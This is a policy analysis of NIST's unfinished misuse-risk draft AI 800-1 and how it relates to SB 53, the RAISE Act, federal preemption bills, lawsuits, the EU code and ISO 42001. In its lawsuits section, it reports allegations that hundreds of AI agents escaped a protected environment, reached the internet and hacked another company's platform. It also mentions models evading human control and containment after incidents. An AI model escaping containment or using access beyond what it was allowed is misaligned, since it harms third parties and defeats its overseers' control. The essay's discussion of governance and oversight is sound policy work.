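A contract can also make NIST guidance binding. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must follow a NIST security standard, SP 800-171, because the Pentagon writes it into their contracts. A buyer could do the same with a draft, but the contract would have to give the draft's date, because "AI 800-1" alone could mean either of two drafts with different advice. It is unclear whether any government contract or purchasing rule mentions the draft.

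The third route is a negligence case, in which a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. The court may consider government guidelines and industry practice as evidence, but it is not bound by either. Draft status matters less here because the plaintiff does not need to show that the text was binding. A draft can help show that the company had warning of a danger and that a precaution was available.

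A company also cannot always defend itself by showing that its competitors ignored the same advice. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court ruled against tugboat owners who had lost barges in a storm, because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

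If someone cited AI 800-1 against a developer in court, the developer could reasonably reply that NIST never finalized the guidance and softened some of it between the two drafts. That would reduce the text's weight, but the other side could probably still use it.

### Another NIST draft as a benchmark

Lawyers already expect some unfinished NIST texts to be used in this way. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), an alert to the law firm's clients, is about the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to organisations that build or use AI. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting AI-enabled attacks.

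The profile was an "Initial Preliminary Draft" with comments due by January 30, 2026, but Crowell & Moring thought it could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company had been careful enough. The firm also expected the Pentagon to consider the profile when it writes a security framework for the AI it buys. Congress ordered that framework in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026.

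The same could in principle happen to AI 800-1, which is more detailed on misuse and has been through two rounds of comment. But the Cyber AI Profile builds on a finished framework that many organisations already use, so regulators and judges are likely to know its categories, and NIST was still working on the profile when the alert came out. AI 800-1 doesn't build on a finished framework like that, and a defendant could point out that NIST seems to have stopped work on it. The alert is also a prediction by a firm that sells compliance advice, not a report of a court using the profile.

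### Could the draft count under California's SB 53?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

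California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model weights. The list covers most of AI 800-1's subjects, but the act does not name NIST.

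The act does not define "national standards", and its wording elsewhere supports arguments on both sides. California's Department of Technology must review some of the act's definitions every year in light of "widely accepted" national and international standards. The clause on frameworks omits "widely accepted", which suggests that a less established text might count there. But the section on reporting incidents uses the term "guidance documents", which fits texts like AI 800-1, so the use of "national standards" in the clause on frameworks suggests that such texts might not count.

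The draft is also hard to describe as "industry-consensus best practices." NIST drew on company practice and expert comments, but it never published a version that resolved the second round of comments. A company would have little basis for presenting the draft as a settled national standard or industry consensus, but it could accurately say that it had consulted a NIST draft.

The question matters less than it might, because the clause requires developers to describe their approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its analysis that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures and that developers had to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. Other summaries make the clause sound stronger. The California Governor's Office (2025) described a framework showing how the company "has incorporated" standards,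 and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to a developer's "alignment" with them. The committee's reading is closest to the statute. A developer that discussed the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST finished in 2023, and never mentioned AI 800-1 would have a good argument that it had complied.

An earlier, more demanding version of the bill, summarised on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page, called for a protocol describing a developer's testing procedures "in specific detail" and for independent audits from 2030. The final act has no audit requirement.

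The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. An open reference to standards fits that view, since legislators do not have to amend the act each time a standards body publishes something new. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that agencies should be able to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the result. The fate of AI 800-1 supports this objection, because an open reference works only if someone finishes the standards, and SB 53 does not assign that job to anyone.

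### How a company could make the draft binding on itself

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. A voluntary NIST draft can therefore become enforceable in California if a developer promises in its framework to follow it.

Suppose a company's framework says it will follow the second draft's advice on red teams and give each team at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the company then withholds that information to save time, it has broken its own framework and risks a penalty. It may also have made a misleading statement about its compliance, which the act prohibits unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A promise to "consider" delaying a risky release, which is how much of AI 800-1 is worded, would be much harder to break.

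This gives a careful legal department a reason to cite the draft only as background or to leave it out. A company gains little by promising to follow a text that no regulator asked for, and it could be in violation if it breaks that promise. Companies have the same incentive with finished texts, but citing those at least helps them answer the question about national standards.

Federal guidance can also replace a state duty, but only for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that follows that document then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, which allow 15 days for most critical incidents and 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. AI 800-1 is a poor candidate because its advice centres on sharing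 verified cases of misuse with databases and other developers, not on deadlines for reporting to the authorities.

### Where SB 53 and AI 800-1 differ on risk

The two texts also cover different dangers. SB 53 covers *catastrophic* risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that evade human control. It does not include non-consensual sexual images, which AI 800-1 addresses.

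SB 53 and AI 800-1 differ most on cyber-attacks. SB 53 counts an attack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal closely directing a model through a break-in is a standard case of misuse in AI 800-1's cyber appendix, but it would not meet this part of California's definition.

SB 53 is stricter than AI 800-1 about what counts as already available. Its exclusion for public information applies only when people can find substantially similar information from "a source other than a foundation model". Suppose a new model can generate instructions for a dangerous procedure that are in no book or website, but a rival's model can already generate them. Under AI 800-1, the rival's model is part of the baseline, so the new model adds little marginal risk. Under SB 53, the rival's model does not make the information count as public, though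 the developer might still argue that its own model did not contribute "materially" to the harm. A company that followed AI 800-1 closely could therefore still leave a gap in the framework it needs for California.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law uses almost the same words about standards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought the law into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

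The operative sections, published by the New York State Senate, do not name NIST either. They differ from California's in a few ways that matter for AI 800-1:

- A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the incorporation of standards, where California asks how it "approaches" it.
- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act.

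The last of these is the most promising route for a NIST text. The office could probably issue a rule explaining what counts as a national standard and whether drafts qualify. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. It is unclear whether the office plans such a rule.

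New York is already preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office opened registration for large developers in November and that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. Illinois has enacted a third frontier law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

### Federal preemption

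Federal law can override, or *preempt*, state law, and under one of its own clauses SB 53 does not apply where this happens. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not by itself cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Congress would have to pass a statute, or a court would have to rule against the state, and neither appears to have happened.

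Several proposals in Congress would change this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also put existing federal programmes into law. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

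Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Of all the proposals, this one could give AI 800-1 the most weight. Under a duty of care, someone has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Detailed government guidance would be obvious evidence of that, though a final version would be much better evidence than a draft.

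Other bills rely more on direct powers or broad oversight. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another, H.R. 9925, as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or support the AI industry, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

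It is unclear whether any of these bills names NIST or the centre as the source of the standards developers would have to meet. OpenAI has proposed something close to this in a blueprint that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would turn the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law, preempt the states and strengthen the centre. If Congress gave the centre the job of writing standards, AI 800-1 would be an obvious starting point, but the centre would still have to decide to use it.

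A California bill would require AI models to follow federal screening standards meant to guard against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The bill refers to federal standards much more directly than SB 53, which lets developers decide which government's standards to use and for what purpose.

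### Two lawsuits that may test reasonable care

Courts may decide what counts as careful AI development before Congress does. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

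The same month, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. It also alleges that OpenAI took days to discover this. The plaintiffs are seeking court orders rather than damages.

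It is unclear whether either set of plaintiffs cites AI 800-1, but it would not fit their case well, because the nonprofits' complaint opens with models that acted without human direction and NIST limited the draft to deliberate misuse by people. If NIST had finished the guidance and adopted the Institute for Security and Technology's insider-threat proposal, the plaintiffs would have had federal guidance much closer to their case.

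SB 53 does not block such suits, since it preserves rights and remedies under other laws. New York's act has a similar clause, but it gives private parties no right to sue over violations of the act itself.

### The EU code and the ISO standard

Lawmakers increasingly favor requiring developers to write and publish a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws already passed. Developers who want outside guidance on writing a framework can now use two finished international texts.

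| Text | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | Misuse thresholds | Safeguards | Disclosure | Cites AI 800-1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Independent experts working with the EU's AI Office | Companies that sign it | Yes, set by each company | Yes | Reports to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Unclear |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A joint committee of two international standards bodies | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | No | General controls | Mostly to customers and other interested parties | No |

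The EU code is the closer substitute for AI 800-1. Its final version came out in July 2025, four months after comments closed on the second NIST draft. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the act places cybersecurity and reporting requirements on models that pose a "systemic risk", and companies can use the code to show that they meet those requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. The European Commission's power to fine developers of systemic-risk models was due to begin in August 2026.

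Every signatory must assess four risks. Two of them, cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are close to AI 800-1's main subjects. The other two are loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and decides in advance which level of risk it will accept. It must allow a safety margin and may not release a model while the risk is unacceptable.

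The code is stricter than the second NIST draft, which dropped the thresholds. But it has the same weakness as the first draft, because each company still chooses its own limits. A developer that doesn't sell models in Europe also has no legal reason to follow the code.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI across a whole organisation. A company assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems, chooses controls and checks whether they work, and an outside auditor can certify the result. It counts as an international standard under SB 53. The joint committee published it in December 2023, seven months before the first draft of AI 800-1, so the standard cannot have relied on NIST's text. A bank that uses AI to sort loan applications can earn the same certificate as a frontier developer, and the standard does not require either to test whether a model could help someone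 make a biological weapon.

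## Does the lack of a finished government text matter?

A final version of AI 800-1 would have given outsiders a common standard for judging what AI companies say about misuse, but companies would not have been required to meet it. People who commented on the drafts disagreed about how useful it would be.

Almost all the public argument about the draft dates from its two comment periods, which ended in September 2024 and March 2025. Since then, no official or former member of the institute's staff appears to have argued publicly for finishing or dropping it. Critics did react to the institute's renaming in June 2025, for example in Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, but they addressed the centre's new name and mission rather than this guidance.

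### A text, an institution and pressure to comply

When the draft went unfinished, developers could have lost a text, an institution that keeps the text up to date, or a reason to follow it. These losses differ a good deal in size, though people often treat them as one.

The lack of a finished text is the smallest loss, because both drafts were still online in March 2026 and specialists still use them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide from outside government, cites the first draft. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cites the second. Readers still lack NIST's response to the last round of comments and a version that the agency endorses.

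The centre still exists and can still write advice on managing risk. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA released a finished first version of ten practices on AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to verify and strengthen containment after an incident before they let an agent resume work. The centre is therefore willing to tell companies to wait until they have fixed a problem. This counts against the idea that AI 800-1 stalled because nobody in government would give such advice. But the practices leave out deliberate misuse, because they cover only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The centre has not decided to keep its guidance on misuse current.

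Developers were under little pressure to follow the draft from the start. The Commerce Department's reporting rule would have added some pressure, but the department never finished it, and a final version of AI 800-1 could not have replaced that rule. State laws now push large developers to publish safety frameworks, but they don't direct developers to this draft.

### Can outsiders check what a company says?

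*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), written by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. It contrasts this with cars, aircraft and medicines, where the manufacturer's own assurance is not enough. A vendor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason not to upset that developer.

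Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to set up a federal clearinghouse that would oversee auditing firms and accredit them against minimum standards. An opt-in industry fee would fund the audits. Most importantly, the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each developer, so developers could no longer choose a lenient one. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to relying on agencies alone, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent.

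The centre tests models, and by May 2026 it had agreements with at least five US developers, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). But developers take part voluntarily and the centre shares its results with them in confidence, so outsiders learn little from the tests. Other outside testing is often shallow. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, has proposed a scale of assurance levels for audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that the lowest level, which involves some outside testing with limited access, resembles the external evaluations that labs use now.

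Finishing AI 800-1 is not among the Federation's four proposals. But an accredited auditor would need something to audit against, and the draft could have served that purpose. In the draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised outside evaluators to review the records it recommended that developers keep, especially those on threat profiles, testing, release and monitoring.

Suppose two companies each test a model on a set of dangerous tasks, and both models have a 10% chance of solving any given task in one attempt. The first company allows one attempt and reports a score of about 10%. The second allows ten independent attempts, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A reader would think the second model far more dangerous. The institute did not fix the number of attempts, so following the draft would not have made the scores equal. But it did ask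 developers to describe each test in enough detail for others to reproduce it, so the reader could see that the difference came from the number of attempts.

A sceptic can fairly object that a common text is no help if the company still chooses the examiner, since the second draft made independence one of several factors in choosing a red team. Stanford HAI's *Response to U.S. AI Safety Institute's Request for Comment* (2024) had instead urged the institute to strengthen its guidance on third-party evaluations. According to fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, even Anthropic has written that "self-assessment is not enough". The Federation's plan needs both a standard and an independent examiner, and a finished AI 800-1 would have supplied only a first attempt at the standard.

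Researchers could test how useful the standard is by giving the same company reports to several groups of experts, some with the draft as a checklist and some without, and comparing how often the experts within each group agree. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI 800-1. Outsiders can assess companies' policies without the draft, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does using quotations from the policies. But a policy is a set of promises, and it is harder for outsiders to judge whether a test result is sound.

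### Smaller developers and the missing template

Unlike a leading lab, a small developer may not be able to pay people to design a safety policy from scratch, so it may need to use someone else's. It may not even know whether it needs one.

In 2024, GovAI estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the size and training criteria in Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model. It thought that few of them, if any, posed a serious risk. The definition also depends on "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, which is not as easy to establish as size, so GovAI feared that some companies would be more cautious than necessary. It considered NIST the best-placed body in the executive branch to clarify the definition, for example by saying that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations were likely to be covered and that image-only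 models were not.

GovAI also wanted the guidance to rank the practices by priority and offer lighter versions for less capable models. A final version might have helped many small developers mainly by excusing them from most of the practices.

The institute's second draft kept the order's definition. It added that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources, but did not spell out a lighter version.

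Private organisations have filled some of the gap. METR has drafted an example safety framework for "pre-frontier" AI, cited in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). For safeguards, developers can consult GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), which covers nearly the same subject as AI 800-1's fifth objective. It describes the evidence for, and limitations of, training data filtering, later training, monitoring, access control and pre-release testing.

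These guides may be as good as anything NIST would have written, but a small company still has to work out which of them a customer or regulator will recognise. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, argued in 2024 that fragmented frameworks create costs that smaller companies cannot afford, which benefits the largest ones. It asked NIST to build AI 800-1 on the existing frameworks. The Alliance was one of the first draft's sharper critics, but it too wanted a common reference. There seems to be no survey of which guides small developers use or whether official status matters to them.

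### Limits that companies set and revise

Companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and they can change their limits. Google DeepMind promises to update its framework at least once a year, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and most of its capability levels help define which risks it will accept. Frequent revision is reasonable while the science is changing, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a new limit is better or just more convenient for the company.

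A final AI 800-1 would probably have done less about this than it seems, because the institute had dropped its risk thresholds by the second draft. That change was partly in line with advice from GovAI, which had said that comparing estimated risk with a risk threshold should not decide whether a company releases a model. But GovAI also wanted NIST to recommend thresholds in a broader sense, including thresholds for what a model can do. In the second draft, the institute did not recommend that developers set in advance the level of ability that would trigger each protection.

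Government advice could still have helped by getting companies to set limits before testing, as the Center for AI Policy asked. This would be useful even if every company chose a different limit. It is unclear whether companies now adjust their limits to fit their models. Finding out would require comparing the date of each revision with the date the company learned that a model was close to the old limit. Outsiders can often find the revision date, but the other date is usually in internal records.

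### What the United States can offer abroad

Standards can set "a comparable baseline for evaluations" and turn general rules into clear guidelines, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). A country with a finished text can propose it as a starting point for an international one. On misuse, the United States has only a draft that it no longer promotes, while the European Union has a finished code with advice on thresholds and release decisions. This makes the centre's task of guarding against burdensome foreign rules harder, because a government can resist another's text more easily when it has an alternative to offer.

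The centre's work with other countries on automated evaluations shows that the United States can still influence testing methods without AI 800-1. A final version might also have followed earlier international work. GovAI wanted NIST to align the guidance with companies' commitments at the Seoul summit, a G7 code of conduct and a British policy paper, all of which predated the first draft.

The loss abroad is therefore plausible but hard to measure. Good evidence would be committee papers showing that foreign delegates borrowed from the draft or that its unfinished status held back American delegates, but no such papers appear to be public.

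### How quickly does a 2025 draft age?

The draft is most clearly dated in its coverage of AI agents. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology policy think tank ITIF, had already asked for advice on systems of several agents, where misuse can spread from one to the next, in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). GovAI wanted advice on monitoring agents after release. In March 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology was still asking NIST to add agents to its list of challenges. It warned that when agents act on the results of earlier decisions, the link between the original deployer's intent and the outcome weakens, which makes it harder to say who is liable.

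Much of the draft should last longer than that. A developer in 2026 can still list likely attackers, test a model before release and plan for incidents, whatever the model can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also built updating into its advice. For example, it suggested that developers compare earlier predictions with the harm similar models had caused.

But each company can update only its own records. The draft's shared examples, such as its suggested access rules for different biological abilities, have not changed since January 2025. If a model can now complete a step that the institute assumed would need a trained person, a developer that copies the old access rule may give too many people too much help. If people who test current models reviewed the draft, they would learn how many of its recommendations have this problem. NIST recently revised its catalogue of attacks on AI systems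 to cover agents, so it evidently thinks some texts of this kind go out of date quickly.

### Was voluntary advice worth finishing?

The simplest argument on the other side is that AI 800-1 was voluntary, so companies could ignore it if it was inconvenient. The Institute for Security and Technology answered this in its comments on the second draft, saying that good risk management might prepare a company for regulation, give it access to government contracts, and help it attract staff, customers and investors. It cited a report by the consultancy Bain in which organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from their AI work as those without one. This is weak evidence, because a well-run company may be good at both responsible AI and profiting from AI without one causing the other.

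NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, is a better precedent. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as widely adopted even after Trump revoked the order that had promoted it, so organisations clearly do use some voluntary NIST advice. But the comparison is limited because any organisation can adopt the general framework at modest cost, while AI 800-1 recommends that a handful of companies consider delaying their most valuable products.

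There is no confirmed case of a developer changing a safeguard or a release because of the draft, and such a case would be the most direct evidence of an effect. Because the draft was never final, this doesn't show that a finished version would also have failed, but anyone who expects a large effect is relying on analogy.

### Was the science ready?

SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, welcomed the first draft as a productive first step but thought methods for understanding and reducing misuse risk were still at an early stage. It asked NIST to supply technical guidance for every practice and to label a practice "aspirational" if no guidance existed. Otherwise, developers might be criticized for not following a practice that nobody yet knew how to carry out.

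The AI Alliance found a contradiction in the first draft. The institute listed seven unsolved challenges and then made recommendations that assumed developers had solved them. For example, it told developers to assess threat profiles without explaining how to draw up or rank them. The Alliance wanted NIST to recommend research instead of expecting companies to apply protocols that did not exist.

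The institute accepted part of this criticism. It added a note to the second draft saying that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, and that the practices may then mainly help make progress towards them. But the note is general, so a developer still can't tell which practices are ready to use.

Other commenters took the same uncertainty as a reason to ask for more guidance. *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked for more detail on model theft, red teams and the response to misuse after release. Developers were going to release models whether or not the methods were mature, and advice that separated tested methods from untested ones would have helped them choose. SIIA's labels would have made that distinction, so its request is better read as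 a way to finish the text than as a reason to leave it unfinished.

In a companion article, Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, said that getting the draft right mattered more than publishing it quickly. Two years later, that is a weaker reason to delay guidance on testing, because NIST has since published guidance on benchmarks and statistics. The reason still holds for safeguards. A good check would be for several teams to test the same safeguard independently. If their results differed widely, it would be too early for NIST to tell developers how much protection is enough.

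### The burden on open models

Some critics thought that finishing the first draft would have done harm. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom called the draft "inherently hostile" to open models. Jung (2024) pointed out in *Comments of TechFreedom* that a developer that gives its weights to everyone cannot protect them from theft, restrict who uses them or return users to an earlier version. Yet the institute recommended all three measures without saying which advice applied to open developers.

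Jung also noticed mixed messages from the government. Four days after the first draft came out, another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published a report on open models that recommended weighing the added risks and benefits of open weights. Jung found only one mention of weighing benefits in the institute's draft, in a footnote on the last page. He asked for two separate guides, one for open models and one for closed ones. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and writing in a personal capacity, was disappointed that the institute had treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought".

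These comments all address the first draft. The AI Alliance later reported on its page about the comment that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. A comparison of the main requests with that draft broadly supports this.

| Request in 2024 | Made by | Response in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a model's risk with that of existing tools | AI Alliance, SIIA, Jung | Adopted |
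| Advise other firms in the supply chain | AI Alliance, SIIA, Stanford HAI | Adopted, mostly in one short section |
| Adapt the advice to open models | AI Alliance, SIIA, Jung, Center for Data Innovation, GovAI | Partly adopted, with no separate guide |
| Weigh benefits as well as risks | AI Alliance, Jung | Partly adopted |
| Label practices that are not yet feasible | SIIA | One general note |

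CDT thought the second draft gave developers more robust guidance on weighing benefits against risks when deciding whether to release a model, and called the whole text "a marked improvement". The case for stopping the project was therefore weaker in January 2025 than in September 2024, and NIST let it go dormant after it had addressed much of the criticism.

Any honest guide has to state that developers cannot recall an open model if it proves dangerous, so no redraft could remove the conflict over open models. The AI Alliance argued that openness also lets many more people find and fix flaws. Which effect is larger probably depends on the danger, since a software flaw is easier to repair than the damage from a biological weapon. If the draft had led a developer to keep a useful and fairly harmless model closed, that would be evidence of the harm critics feared, but no example has come to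 light.

### Could the advice have hardened into law?

SIIA also worried that legislators might write a final text into law, making a duty of advice that developers could sensibly treat as an aim. It warned that they had begun to do this with NIST guidance, and cited Colorado's AI act as an example. SIIA was most concerned about Objective 5, under which a developer widens access to a model only after adequately managing the misuse risk. The institute let each organisation choose its own risk tolerance, but SIIA predicted that people would expect zero chance of harm.

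Colorado is a milder example than the warning suggests. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the state's original act recognised NIST's general framework as a basis for a defence, so a company could protect itself by following the framework but did not break the law merely by choosing another approach. Such a defence still puts some pressure on companies, because those without it are more legally exposed. The arrangement was also temporary, as the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026.

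Companies face regulation even though AI 800-1 is unfinished, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Without a settled federal text on misuse to cite, legislators must write the details themselves, leave them vague or borrow from Europe. SIIA's members might like none of these options better than a voluntary NIST guide that begins many of its recommendations with "consider".

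SIIA also feared that detailed reports on safeguards could help attackers and expose companies to lawsuits. The institute responded by letting developers limit what they share, in some cases to national security authorities only. This reduces the danger but leaves the public with less to check.

SIIA criticized the draft, but it would have considered losing the institute worse than losing the text. In their article, Abbate and Lekas said that SIIA would keep pressing for a law to make the institute permanent and for the resources it needed.

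### Would direct testing achieve more?

Testers can find dangers that a guide can only tell a company how to look for. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for independent checks before release that would flag models capable of catastrophic harm and verify that they have sufficient guardrails. The centre could run these checks, or private "independent verification organisations" could, an idea that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have put into draft bills.

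Several writers who favour testing want to build up the centre first. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the government's current capacity insufficient and proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* discusses a bigger budget and a legal mandate, and quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who wants the United States to be able to do what Britain's institute does.

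The best argument for leaving AI 800-1 unfinished is probably that finishing it would take specialists away from testing new models. The centre has $10 million a year, and it needs the same kind of people for testing as for the biological and cyber appendices. If they can find a serious flaw before release with a month of testing, that may be a better use of their time than working on a guide that companies are free to ignore.

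However, a test also requires a decision about what counts as a sufficient guardrail. If no definition has been published, whoever runs the test decides. A contribution to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the White House's 2026 testing arrangement for this reason. It argues that, under Executive Order 14409, the same authority sets the standards and verifies whether a model falls under them, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. It suggests that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. A public text would let even more people catch mistakes, as the commenters on AI 800-1 did when they pointed out advice that open developers could not follow.

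Pre-release tests also leave out much of what the draft covered, such as monitoring for misuse after release, and they exclude developers that have no agreement with the government. The best evidence on whether testing achieves more would be a record of models that developers changed or delayed because of the centre's findings. The centre and the developers have that information, but their agreements keep it confidential.
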